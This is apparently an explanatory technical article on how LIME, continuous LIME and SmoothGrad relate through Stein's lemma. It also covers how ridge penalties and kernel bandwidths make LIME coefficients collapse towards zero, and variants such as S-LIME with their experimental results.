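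Real models return slightly inexact numbers, if only because computers round. If each output may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, Berahas and colleagues add $2\sqrt d\,\epsilon/\sigma$ to the forward-difference bound, and the total is smallest at $\sigma=2\sqrt{\epsilon/L}$. Take $L=1$. For single-precision outputs near 1, the final rounding alone makes $\epsilon$ about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the best step is about 0.0005. If a commercial service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the best step is 0.14, almost 300 times larger. With one feature, the guaranteed error at that step is also 0.14. Central differences with $M=1$ reduce this error to 0.03, at a larger step of 0.25.

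## What does the fit recover when the neighbourhood keeps a fixed size?

In practice, the neighbourhood keeps a fixed size. With binning off, the LIME package perturbs each feature by a full standard deviation, and users of continuous LIME pick a $\sigma$ and keep it. When the samples are Gaussian, the fitted slopes exactly equal the model's gradient averaged over that neighbourhood, whatever its width. This average is SmoothGrad.

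This is the first theorem in the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Let $a$ be a random input from a Gaussian centred on the anchor point $x_0$, with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In the limit of infinitely many samples,

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x_0)=\text{C-LIME}(x_0)=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big).$$

In the usual case $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, the coefficient of feature $j$ is just the covariance of the output with that feature, divided by $\sigma^2$.

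### Proof by integration by parts

The second equality is the least-squares slope formula from the previous section, with $C=\Sigma$. The first is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. For one feature, write $a=x_0+Z$ and let $p$ be the Gaussian density of $Z$. Its derivative is $p'(z)=-\tfrac{z}{\sigma^2}\,p(z)$, so

$$\int f(x_0+z)\,z\,p(z)\,dz=-\sigma^2\!\int f(x_0+z)\,p'(z)\,dz=\sigma^2\!\int f'(x_0+z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

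The last step uses integration by parts to move the derivative from $p$ to $f$. The boundary terms vanish because $p$ decays faster than $f$ grows. Since $Z$ has mean zero, the left side is the covariance of $Z$ and the output, and the right side is $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative. Dividing both sides by $\sigma^2$ gives the result. With several features, $\nabla p(z)=-\Sigma^{-1}z\,p(z)$, and the same steps give $\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$.

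The running example $x_1^3+3x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$ confirms this. In terms of the perturbations, the output is $7+9Z_1+3Z_2+3Z_1^2+Z_1^3+3Z_1Z_2$. Its covariances with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are $9\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$ and $3\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance $\sigma^2$ gives fitted slopes of $(9+3\sigma^2,\,3)$, which equal the SmoothGrad values computed earlier.

The proof depends on a property that only the Gaussian has, namely that differentiating the density multiplies it by $z$ and a constant. Other sampling distributions give a different average. For samples uniform on $[-h,h]$, the same integration by parts turns the slope into

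$$\frac{3}{4h^3}\int_{-h}^{h}(h^2-t^2)\,f'(x_0+t)\,dt .$$

With uniform noise, the fitted slope is still an average of nearby derivatives, but it gives more weight to those close to the anchor point. For $x^3$ at 1 with $h=1$, the fitted slope is 3.6, while the plain average of the derivative over the same samples is 4. So we shouldn't expect the linear fit and the plain gradient average to agree when both use uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, however many samples we draw.

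### Which models the theorem covers

The theorem is stated for any function $f$, but it does not hold for all of them. The version of Stein's lemma in the paper's appendix requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average, which is still too weak. A step function has derivative zero everywhere except at the jump, so its averaged gradient is zero, but a line fitted across the jump has a nonzero slope. Requiring $f$ to be continuous as well would not be enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 and its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

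Integration by parts requires $f$ to be absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to an axis, meaning that $f$ can be rebuilt by integrating its derivatives along those lines. The function may have kinks. A neural network built from linear layers and the usual activation functions meets this condition, but a decision tree does not. The average of the derivatives must also be finite, which excludes functions that grow extremely fast, such as $e^{x^2}$ once $\sigma^2$ reaches ½. Models with bounded derivatives always meet this second condition.

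For every bounded model, even one with jumps, continuous LIME returns the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. The blurred model $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+Z)]$ is the average output over a Gaussian cloud around $x$. *GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on measuring classifiers' robustness, gives the gradient of $f_\sigma$ as $\mathbb{E}[Z f(x+Z)]/\sigma^2$, which is also the formula for LIME's slope. The formula holds without differentiating $f$ because the average can be written as $\int f(u)\,p(u-x)\,du$, where $x$ appears only in the smooth Gaussian density $p$. The condition above only determines whether the average of the gradients of $f$ equals the gradient of $f_\sigma$.

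The gradient of the blurred model is exactly what a user wants when the blurred model is the one deployed. Randomised smoothing deploys the blurred model because that model comes with a guarantee against small malicious changes to the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such guarantees, explains that the technique works on any black-box model. Running continuous LIME on the original model with the same $\sigma$ then gives the gradient of the deployed model at $x_0$.

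The review also states a result that limits the size of LIME coefficients. If the outputs of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, then $\Psi^{-1}(f_\sigma)$ changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, where $\Psi$ is the cumulative normal curve. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_\sigma$ has length at most $0.40/\sigma$, where 0.40 is the peak of the standard normal density. (*GREAT Score* repeats a bound twice as large.) Even if a classifier's gradient has length 10 at the anchor point, the whole vector of continuous LIME coefficients has length at most 0.40 at $\sigma=1$.

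### How far the average is from the gradient itself

Expand each partial derivative around $x_0$ and average over the cloud. The first-order terms vanish because the noise has mean zero. Of the second-order terms, only the squares $Z_k^2$ survive, each with average $\sigma^2$. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0+Z)]=\nabla f(x_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla(\Delta f)(x_0)+\dots,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives $\partial_k^2f$ over all features. The next term is of order $\sigma^4$. As $\sigma$ goes to 0, only the plain gradient remains. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, accordingly list SmoothGrad and the gradient as two cases of one weighted linear fit. In the running example, the Laplacian is $6x_1$ and its gradient is $(6,0)$, which accounts for the $3\sigma^2$.

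Because the Laplacian sums over every feature, the coefficient of one feature can depend on how widely the others vary. For example, the gradient of $f=x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,0)$ is $(0,0)$, but if the two features have sampling widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the averaged gradient is $(\sigma_2^2,0)$. The first feature gets a positive coefficient that does not depend on its own sampling width. The fit is correct, because raising $x_1$ raises the output wherever $x_2\neq 0$, and most of the samples lie there.

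The surrogate's value at the anchor point also shifts, because it equals $f_\sigma(x_0)$ rather than $f(x_0)$. In the running example with $\sigma=1$, the surrogate gives 10 at the anchor point, while the model gives 7.

The first correction term is reliable only when $\sigma$ is small compared with the distance over which the model bends. For example, the S-shaped curve $\Psi(2x)$ has levelled off at $x_0=2$, where its derivative is 0.00027. At $\sigma=0.1$ the averaged derivative is 0.00036, and the two-term formula gives 0.00035. At $\sigma=1$ much of the cloud reaches the steep part of the curve, so the averaged derivative is 0.072, about 270 times the derivative at the anchor point, but the two-term formula gives only 0.008. The levelling off in this example is the same saturation problem that makes plain gradients look uninformative.

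In one large family of models, $f$ applies a curve to a weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression does. The width then affects only the overall scale of the average gradient, because the gradient at every point is a multiple of the weight vector and so the average is too. Agarwal and colleagues call this proportionality. They state it for linear models, where the multiple is 1, but their proof covers any such curve.

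Proportionality guarantees the direction of LIME's explanation for the 16-feature logistic classifier at a width of one standard deviation, where the error bounds in the previous section guaranteed nothing. For an anchor point on the decision boundary, the gradient has length 0.75, and continuous LIME at $\sigma=1$ returns a vector of length 0.34 in exactly the same direction. The ranking of the features and the ratios between their coefficients are therefore right, but every coefficient is less than half the size of the corresponding partial derivative. For a network with interactions between features, the direction is not guaranteed.

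### What the experiments add

The theorem is about averages over infinitely many samples, so Agarwal and colleagues tested how quickly finite samples get there. They used three classification tasks:

- a simulated set of 1,000 points with two features, in two clusters centred on $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$
- records of 10,503 Polish companies, with 15 standardised features, to predict bankruptcy
- 12,330 online shopping sessions, with 11 standardised features, to predict a purchase

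For each, they trained a two-layer neural network with 10 nodes per hidden layer and the ELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU. Test accuracy ranged from 96% to 99.8%. They then explained every test input with both methods at $\sigma=1$ and measured the L1 distance between the two explanations, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients.

The average distance fell as the number of perturbations grew, and on all three datasets the two methods nearly agreed at about 100 perturbations. Experiments on the bankruptcy data with $\sigma^2=0.01$, $0.1$ and $1$ showed the faster agreement at smaller $\sigma$ mentioned earlier. On the same data, the methods agreed more slowly for a version of the network trained for 16 epochs instead of 60, which was 86% accurate instead of 96%.

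Since these networks meet the conditions of Stein's lemma, the equality must hold, and the experiments measure sampling noise. L1 distance is also an absolute measure. If the networks output probabilities, the 0.40 cap keeps the coefficients at $\sigma=1$ small, so a small distance between them is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

The experiments also do not compare either method with the plain gradient. A width of 1 is one standard deviation of each standardised feature, and with 15 features a typical sample lies nearly 4 units from the anchor point. Two methods that average over a region this large can agree perfectly and still be far from the gradient at its centre.

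SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples than continuous LIME. In both methods the random error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, but the constants differ. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof of this rate for SmoothGrad. For $f=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, which curves equally in all directions, a variance calculation gives continuous LIME about $(d+4)/2$ times the squared error of SmoothGrad for the same number of samples. That is a factor of 3 with two features and 9.5 with 15. LIME's error is larger because each query returns a single number, from which the regression has to separate $d$ effects, while each SmoothGrad sample gives all $d$ derivatives.

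### Closer to the gradient, or more stable

The guarantee that nearby inputs get similar explanations, which continuous LIME inherits from SmoothGrad, is the second theorem of Agarwal and colleagues. If the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, then in the limit of infinitely many samples the explanations at two anchor points $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. A small $\sigma$ brings the explanation closer to the gradient at the anchor point but also makes the explanation less stable.

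The constant is too small, though, as $f(x)=|x|$ shows. The gradient is $-1$ or $1$, so $G=1$. Its average around $x$ is the probability that a sample lands above 0 minus the probability that it lands below, which is $2\Psi(x/\sigma)-1$. At $x=0$ this average changes at a rate of $2\times0.399/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the theorem's bound of $0.5/\sigma$.

The slip is in a supporting lemma. The proof bounds the difference between two averages by $G$ times $\int|p-q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two Gaussian densities. It then treats this integral as the total variation distance, which is only half of it. Restoring the factor of 2 gives a valid bound of $G/\sigma$. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011), on minimising functions with kinks, had already computed the integral directly and obtained

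$$\frac{2G}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.80\,G}{\sigma}.$$

That paper also proves that no smaller constant works, and the worst case is again an absolute-value function. So the theorem holds with 0.80 in place of 0.5, and its qualitative conclusion is unchanged.

If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the continuous LIME explanation changes at a rate of at most $0.48/\sigma^2$, however large the model's gradient is. This follows from differentiating the formula for $\nabla f_\sigma$. The bound also holds for models with jumps, and it is tighter than the bound that depends on $G$ whenever $G$ exceeds about $0.6/\sigma$.

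How much closeness does stability cost? For $|x|$ at the anchor point 0.1, the gradient is 1. Continuous LIME gives 0.95 at $\sigma=0.05$ and 0.08 at $\sigma=1$. If the anchor point moves to $-0.1$, both coefficients change sign. That is a change of 1.9 for the narrow cloud and only 0.16 for the wide one. The wide cloud gives the more stable explanation, but only because it hardly registers a slope that is as steep as this model ever gets. (An explanation that gave every feature zero for every input would be perfectly stable.)

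Agarwal and colleagues tested stability by drawing 10 neighbours of each test input, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and recording the largest L1 distance between the input's explanation and a neighbour's. With $\sigma=1$, this distance approached zero on all three datasets as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad's distance levelled off closer to zero than continuous LIME's, sometimes after only 200 perturbations, which its smaller sampling noise would explain.

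Stability across *random seeds* is a separate matter and need not worsen at small $\sigma$. Tan and colleagues repeatedly explained images using Gaussian sampling with 1,024 samples, then compared the 20 top-ranked image patches across runs. Their overlap measure, which is 1 when two runs pick the same 20 patches, stayed between 0.910 and 0.915 for widths from 0.25 to 5.

### When the samples centre on the training data

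Everything so far assumed that the samples centre on the anchor point. For tables without binning, the LIME package's Gaussian samples centre on the training mean $\mu$, and only the kernel weights $\exp(-\|x-x_0\|^2/2\nu^2)$ make the fit local. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, instead contrasts continuous LIME's Gaussian samples around the input with ordinary LIME's uniform random sampling, which is a less important difference for tables.

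Stein's lemma can handle this after one extra step. Tan and colleagues show that a weighted fit is equivalent to an unweighted fit on samples from a different distribution, whose density is the original density times the weight, rescaled to total 1. Here both factors are Gaussian in shape. Multiplying them adds their exponents,

$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|x-x_0\|^2}{2\nu^2},$$

and completing the square gives another Gaussian, with centre and variance

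$$m=\frac{\nu^2\mu+\sigma^2x_0}{\nu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the fitted slopes therefore equal the gradient averaged over a cloud of width $s$ around $m$. They are SmoothGrad explanations of the wrong point, somewhere between the average training example and the input that the user asked about. Garreau and von Luxburg use the same two quantities in their analysis of LIME with bins. (Their main text labels the second one $\tilde\sigma$, as though it were a standard deviation, but the integrals in their appendix show that it is the variance.)

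With one standardised feature ($\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$), the package's default bandwidth $\nu=0.75$ and the anchor point $x_0=2$, the weighted sampling distribution has centre $2/1.5625=1.28$ and variance 0.36. For $f=x^3$, the fitted slope is $3(1.28^2+0.36)\approx6.0$, half of the true gradient, 12. At 5,000 samples, the default ridge penalty lowers the slope by only about 0.3%, so nearly all of the gap comes from where the weighted samples are.

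The shift can also reverse the slope's sign. For $f=(x-1.5)^2$, the gradient at 2 is $+1$, but the fitted slope is the gradient at 1.28, which is $-0.44$. A user would conclude that raising the feature lowers the output, when at this input it increases the output.

The case with one feature is the mildest, because the default bandwidth grows with $\sqrt d$ and each added feature moves the centre back towards the training mean. The table shows how the slope changes as features are added. The model is $x_1^3$, which uses only the first feature, and the anchor point has $x_1 = 2$, where the true derivative is 12.

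| Number of features $d$ | Bandwidth $\nu$ | Distance from $\mu$ to $m$, as a share of the distance from $\mu$ to $x_0$ | Width $s$ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 64% | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 31% | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 3 | 10% | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 6 | 3% | 0.99 | 2.9 |

With 16 features, the centre is only a tenth of the way to the anchor point and the cloud is nearly as wide as the training data, so the result is close to a global linear fit. This setting would score very well on a stability test of the kind above, even though two customers with very different records would get almost the same explanation.

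Setting `sample_around_instance` makes $\mu$ equal to $x_0$, which removes the shift but leaves the width in the table unchanged. The slope for $x_1^3$ becomes 13.1 with one feature and 14.7 with 16, much closer to the gradient of 12. The remaining error comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood. Narrowing the bandwidth instead reduces both the shift and the width. At $\nu=0.1$ with one feature, the centre is 1.98 and the slope is 11.8.

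The weighted fit still matches SmoothGrad only because multiplying the Gaussian sampling density by Gaussian weights gives another Gaussian. ALIME, a variant that Tan and colleagues include in their framework, also adds Gaussian noise to the input, but it weights each sample by a distance between neural network encodings. The product of the noise density and these weights is generally not Gaussian, so the fitted slopes need not match an averaged gradient around any point.

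### Using one method in place of the other

If the two methods estimate the same quantity, a program that needs a local linear approximation should work with either. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) tried the swap in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*. (Jabbari also co-authored the equivalence theorem.) Recourse means telling someone whom a model has turned down, for a loan say, what to change to be accepted with the least effort. They look for advice that still works after the lender modifies the model. Their algorithm is provably optimal only for linear models and simple curves applied to them, so they first replace a neural network with a linear approximation at the applicant's data.

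The main experiments used LIME for this, and an appendix used SmoothGrad at a reviewer's suggestion. The table gives the average score for recommendations from the paper's own algorithm. The score combines the size of the recommended changes with a penalty for failing to secure approval under the worst-case modified model.

| Dataset | Allowed change to the model | Weight on the size of the applicant's changes | Price with LIME | Price with SmoothGrad |
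|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| German Credit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| German Credit | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.25 | 4.23 |
| German Credit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| Small Business | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Small Business | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Small Business | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| Small Business | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

When SmoothGrad replaces LIME, no price in the German Credit results moves by more than about 3%, which fits Kyaw and colleagues' statement that the price "barely changes". The statement doesn't fit the Small Business data, where, with the smaller allowed change to the model, the price falls by a factor of roughly four in one setting and six in the other. The spread under LIME is large (1.12 ± 1.86, against 0.30 ± 0.10 with SmoothGrad), so a few recommendations with very high prices could account for much of the difference.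 Their algorithm still had the lowest average price on both datasets after the swap, apart from a near tie in one German Credit setting.

This is weaker evidence for the equivalence than it may seem, because the study compares how much effort the resulting advice takes to follow, not the coefficients. Two rather different linear approximations can lead to advice that takes equally little effort. The Small Business gap doesn't contradict the theorem, since the theorem doesn't cover LIME with bins, a shifted centre or too few samples. Both datasets also contain categorical features, for which Gaussian noise makes little sense.

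*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME as a weighted local fit and cites the result of Tan and colleagues that the same formula covers SmoothGrad and the gradient. The paper studies suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, suppose one sensor reads signal plus background, a second reads only the background, and the model outputs $x_1-x_2$. The gradient is $(1,-1)$ everywhere, so continuous LIME also returns $(1,-1)$ at any width. Both methods therefore give the second sensor as much weight as the first, however wide the neighbourhood, even though its reading alone carries no information about the signal.

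## Why can LIME return zeros when the neighbourhood is made very small?

Without a penalty, narrowing the kernel bandwidth brings LIME's coefficients closer to the gradient, because it concentrates the weight on samples near the anchor point. In the example of $x^3$ at 2, where the gradient is 12, the slope rises from 6.0 at a bandwidth of 0.75 to 11.8 at 0.1. But with 5,000 samples and the LIME package's default ridge penalty, the slope is only 4.8 at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.008 at 0.01.

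The LIME package draws its samples with a spread that does not depend on the bandwidth, then uses the bandwidth to weight them. A narrow bandwidth therefore leaves the samples where they are and gives nearly all of them a weight close to zero. The penalty on the coefficients keeps its full strength, so it outweighs the weighted errors, and the fit sets every coefficient to zero.

### A fixed penalty against a shrinking spread

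With one feature, measured as the distance $z$ from the anchor point, LIME minimises

$$\sum_i\pi_i\big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\beta z_i\big)^2+\lambda\beta^2 .$$

Let $\bar z$ and $\bar f$ be the weighted averages of the $z_i$ and of the outputs. The penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, so the best intercept is $\bar f-\beta\bar z$, as in an ordinary regression. Substituting it and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

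$$\beta\,(S+\lambda)=\sum_i\pi_i(z_i-\bar z)\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big),\qquad S=\sum_i\pi_i(z_i-\bar z)^2 .$$

Without the penalty, the slope would be the same sum divided by $S$. So

$$\beta=\frac{S}{S+\lambda}\times\text{(unpenalised slope)}.$$

$S$ is the weighted spread of the samples, computed as a sum rather than an average because the package uses scikit-learn's *Ridge* for the fit. According to the *Ridge* documentation, the objective is the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

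How large is $S$? Suppose the anchor point is at the training mean and the samples have sampling width $\sigma$. Multiplying the sampling density by the weights gives a Gaussian of width $s=\nu\sigma/\sqrt{\nu^2+\sigma^2}$, as in the previous section, and the total weight is about $ns/\sigma$. Hence

$$S\approx\frac{n s^3}{\sigma}\approx\frac{n\nu^3}{\sigma}\quad\text{for small }\nu .$$

One factor of $\nu$ comes from the falling number of samples within reach, and the other two come from squaring their distances.

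The table shows this for $f(x)=\sin 2x$ at 0, where the gradient is 2, with $n=5000$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=1$. By Stein's lemma, the unpenalised slope is $2e^{-2s^2}$.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Unpenalised slope | Spread $S$ | $S/(S+\lambda)$ | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 1,080 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 119 | 0.99 | 1.68 |
| 0.17 | 1.89 | 24 | 0.96 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 4.9 | 0.83 | 1.63 |
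| 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

As the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficient peaks at about 1.81 and then falls towards zero, so with these settings no bandwidth brings it within 9% of the gradient. The penalty halves the coefficient when $S=\lambda$, which happens here at a bandwidth of about 0.058. More samples lower that bandwidth, but slowly, since reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many queries.

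The result depends on which limit is taken first. LIME's coefficients approach the gradient if $n$ grows first at a fixed bandwidth, which makes the penalty negligible, and the bandwidth shrinks afterwards. If the bandwidth shrinks while $n$ stays fixed, the coefficients go to zero for any model.

LIME shrinks the slope more for unusual inputs. With the default centring, $S$ is multiplied by a further $\exp\!\big(-a^2/2(\sigma^2+\nu^2)\big)$ for an anchor point at distance $a$ from the training mean. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimated slope is 83% of the unpenalised slope for a customer at the mean, but only 5% for a customer three standard deviations away. Someone comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters for the second customer.

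Users can detect the collapse from a low $R^2$, but only after the penalty has shrunk the coefficients substantially. If the model is linear and the penalty multiplies its slope by $c$, then $R^2=1-(1-c)^2$. A coefficient at 83% of its proper size still gives an $R^2$ of 0.97, and one at half its proper size gives 0.75, which many users would accept.

### More features make it worse

With $d$ features, a sample has to be close to the anchor point in all of them at once to keep any weight. The spread in each feature becomes

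$$S\approx\frac{n s^{d+2}}{\sigma^{d}}\approx\frac{n\nu^{d+2}}{\sigma^{d}} .$$

With four features, the penalty shrinks the coefficients as much at a bandwidth of 0.1 as it does at 0.01 with one feature. With 16 features, it halves them at a bandwidth of about 0.8, which is hardly a small neighbourhood, since it is roughly a quarter of the package's default.

Gaudel and colleagues used LIME without binning to explain a random forest's prediction for the same wine at several bandwidths. The forest was trained on the wine data from the UCI repository, which has 13 features. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 also changed the ranking of the features. They give 0.75 as the package's default, but for 13 features the default is $0.75\sqrt{13}\approx2.7$. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that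 neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

The formula makes $S$ more than small enough to explain the zeros. For an anchor point at the training mean, 13 features and 5,000 samples, $S$ is about $5\times10^{-12}$ on average. It is smaller in a typical run, because rare samples that fall very close to the anchor point dominate the average. The nearest of 5,000 samples is typically about 1.4 standard deviations away, and at a bandwidth of 0.1 its weight is around $10^{-43}$.

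A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the zero coefficients at 0.1 happen to equal the gradient in this example. But with $S$ of this size, LIME would have returned the same zeros for a smooth model, so the coefficients carry no information about the forest.

Only the anchor point keeps its weight. The package puts it in the first row at distance zero, which gives it a weight of 1, as the source code at Hugging Face shows. When every other weight is negligible, the fit is effectively a regression on that single point. The surrogate is then a constant equal to the model's output at the anchor point, so its slopes are all zero.

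### Would a different penalty help?

The coefficient tends to the gradient only if $\lambda/S$ goes to zero, so the penalty must shrink faster than $\nu^{d+2}$. Dividing the weights by their total removes the $d$ factors of $\nu$ that come from losing samples, but the spread still shrinks roughly as $\nu^2$, so a fixed penalty eventually outweighs it.

Agarwal and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for continuous LIME in an appendix. With an objective that averages the squared errors, adding a ridge penalty changes the coefficients to

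$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big).$$

For $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, the Continuous LIME explanation is the SmoothGrad explanation times $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, this factor is ½ at $\sigma=1$ and about 0.01 at $\sigma=0.1$. A fixed penalty therefore shrinks the explanation towards zero as the neighbourhood gets smaller, even though Continuous LIME draws its samples at the right scale.

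Setting $\lambda=c\,W\nu^2$, where $W$ is the total weight and $c$ is a small constant, makes the penalty shrink with the neighbourhood. This multiplies every coefficient by about $1/(1+c)$, so their ranking and ratios stay the same. With $c=0.01$, each coefficient shrinks by about 1%. The simplest choice is to use no penalty. This is possible because, according to the LIME documentation, the user can supply any scikit-learn regression that accepts sample weights.

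With one feature, dropping the penalty is enough to fix the problem. At a bandwidth of 0.01, the 5,000 samples still have a total weight of about 50, which is plenty for estimating a slope. With many features, dropping the penalty replaces the zeros with finite differences over long steps. As $\nu$ shrinks with the samples fixed and no penalty, the $d$ nearest samples come to outweigh all the rest by many orders of magnitude. The surrogate then passes exactly through the anchor point and those $d$ samples, so the steps are as long as the distances to them. With one feature, the nearest of 5,000 samples is about 0.00025 away, which is close enough for an excellent estimate of the gradient. With 13 features, the steps are 1.4 or longer, and shrinking the bandwidth further does not shorten them.

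In the 13-feature case, when the bandwidth is below about 0.05, the package also rounds the weight of every point except the anchor to exactly zero. The regression then has only one point, which is not enough to determine 13 slopes.

### Keeping only a few features

Users often ask LIME for only a few features, which affects the limit separately from the penalty. When the samples are Gaussian with independent features, each slope depends only on its own feature's covariance with the output. Given enough samples, dropping a feature from the surrogate therefore does not change the other slopes. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the explanation approaches the gradient with the dropped features' entries set to zero.

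With a finite number of samples, the dropped features still affect the fitted slopes. Their effect on the output acts as noise that shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, just as the steps do, so the ratio of noise to step size stays the same. However close the samples are, each remaining slope keeps a random error of about the length of the omitted part of the gradient divided by $\sqrt n$, or 1.4% of that length at 5,000 samples. A fit with all the features has no such error, because it accounts for their linear effects exactly. If the sampler makes features correlated, a retained feature's slope also includes part of a dropped feature's effect, and more samples don't correct this.

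Selecting fewer features doesn't avoid the penalty's effect in the package either, because the package measures distances over all $d$ features before it selects any. Asking for two features out of 13 therefore leaves the weights just as small. The method in the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues is safer in this respect because it chooses features with the Lasso and then refits them without a penalty, but it can still run out of nearby samples.

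The package also doesn't select features simply by gradient. According to its documentation, when a user requests more than six features, it ranks them by the coefficient times the feature's value at the anchor point. Without binning, that value is the distance from the training mean in standard deviations. A feature exactly at its mean therefore scores zero, and the package drops it first, however steeply the output depends on it.

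### Shrinking the samples themselves

The direct fix is to draw the samples close to the anchor point. Laugel and colleagues recommended this local sampling in 2018, according to SLDS-LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*.

In S-LIME, the variant proposed by Gaudel and colleagues, the user chooses a family of distributions whose width sets how local the explanation is. The algorithm draws $n$ samples from the distribution with the chosen width, queries the model, and fits a linear formula with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. Every sample has weight 1, and there is no ridge penalty. For tables, the distribution is a Gaussian centred on the anchor point. For images and time series, S-LIME fades each part of the input slightly towards a baseline instead of switching it off. This requires inputs that can change gradually, so the method doesn't work for text.

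The gain is easy to see in the spread. Samples drawn with width $\sigma$ have $S=n\sigma^2$ for each feature, whatever $d$ is. At $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,000 samples, that is 50, compared with $5\times10^{-12}$ for the weighted fit with 13 features. Even if someone kept the package's penalty of 1, the coefficients would lose only 2%. (At $\sigma=0.01$ they would lose two thirds, so leaving out the penalty still matters.)

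Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on several kinds of data, and for each they chose the width with the highest average $R^2$. The table gives their results for tabular data. Recall is the share of the features used by the model that appear in the explanation. It can be computed only for models simple enough to inspect.

| Model | Dataset | $R^2$, S-LIME | $R^2$, LIME | Recall, S-LIME | Recall, LIME |
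|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | Compas | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | Diabetes | 0.97 | 0.72 | | |
| Neural network | Compas | 0.79 | 0.31 | | |
| Decision tree | Diabetes | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | Compas | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | Diabetes | 0.62 | 0.58 | | |
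| Random forest | Compas | 0.30 | 0.30 | | |

For the smooth models in the top half, S-LIME is ahead everywhere. For trees and forests there is little between them.

The $R^2$ columns somewhat overstate how well S-LIME performs. Each score is computed on the neighbourhood that the method itself samples, and by Taylor's theorem any smooth function is nearly linear on a small enough neighbourhood, so a score near 1 is expected. The recall columns are better evidence because they compare the explanation with something outside the fit. On the Compas data (criminal records used to predict reoffending), LIME found about half of the features in a logistic regression and S-LIME found all of them.

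Gaudel and colleagues conclude that S-LIME is strictly more faithful than LIME, except for models whose output changes in steps. The VGG16 network on handwritten digits is an exception in their image results, with S-LIME scoring 0.56 and LIME 0.57. S-LIME does clearly better in the other three image comparisons.

S-LIME can also return zeros. If the model is a tree and all the samples land on one flat step, every output is the same, so every coefficient is zero. These zeros are correct in that they equal the gradient, but Gaudel and colleagues call them useless and suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation. A row of zeros can therefore mean either that the model is flat near the anchor point or that the penalty has outweighed the fit, and the two causes call for different remedies.

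### Weight collapse in images

For images, the samples can't be arbitrarily close to the original, because each patch is either on or off. Tan and colleagues calculated the sample weights for an image with 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25. They measure distance $d$ by the square root of the number of patches switched off, and use the kernel without the 2, $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$. A sample with half its patches off then has weight $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. Even with a single patch off, the weight is only about $10^{-7}$, and only about 1 in 50,000 random samples has at most one patch off.

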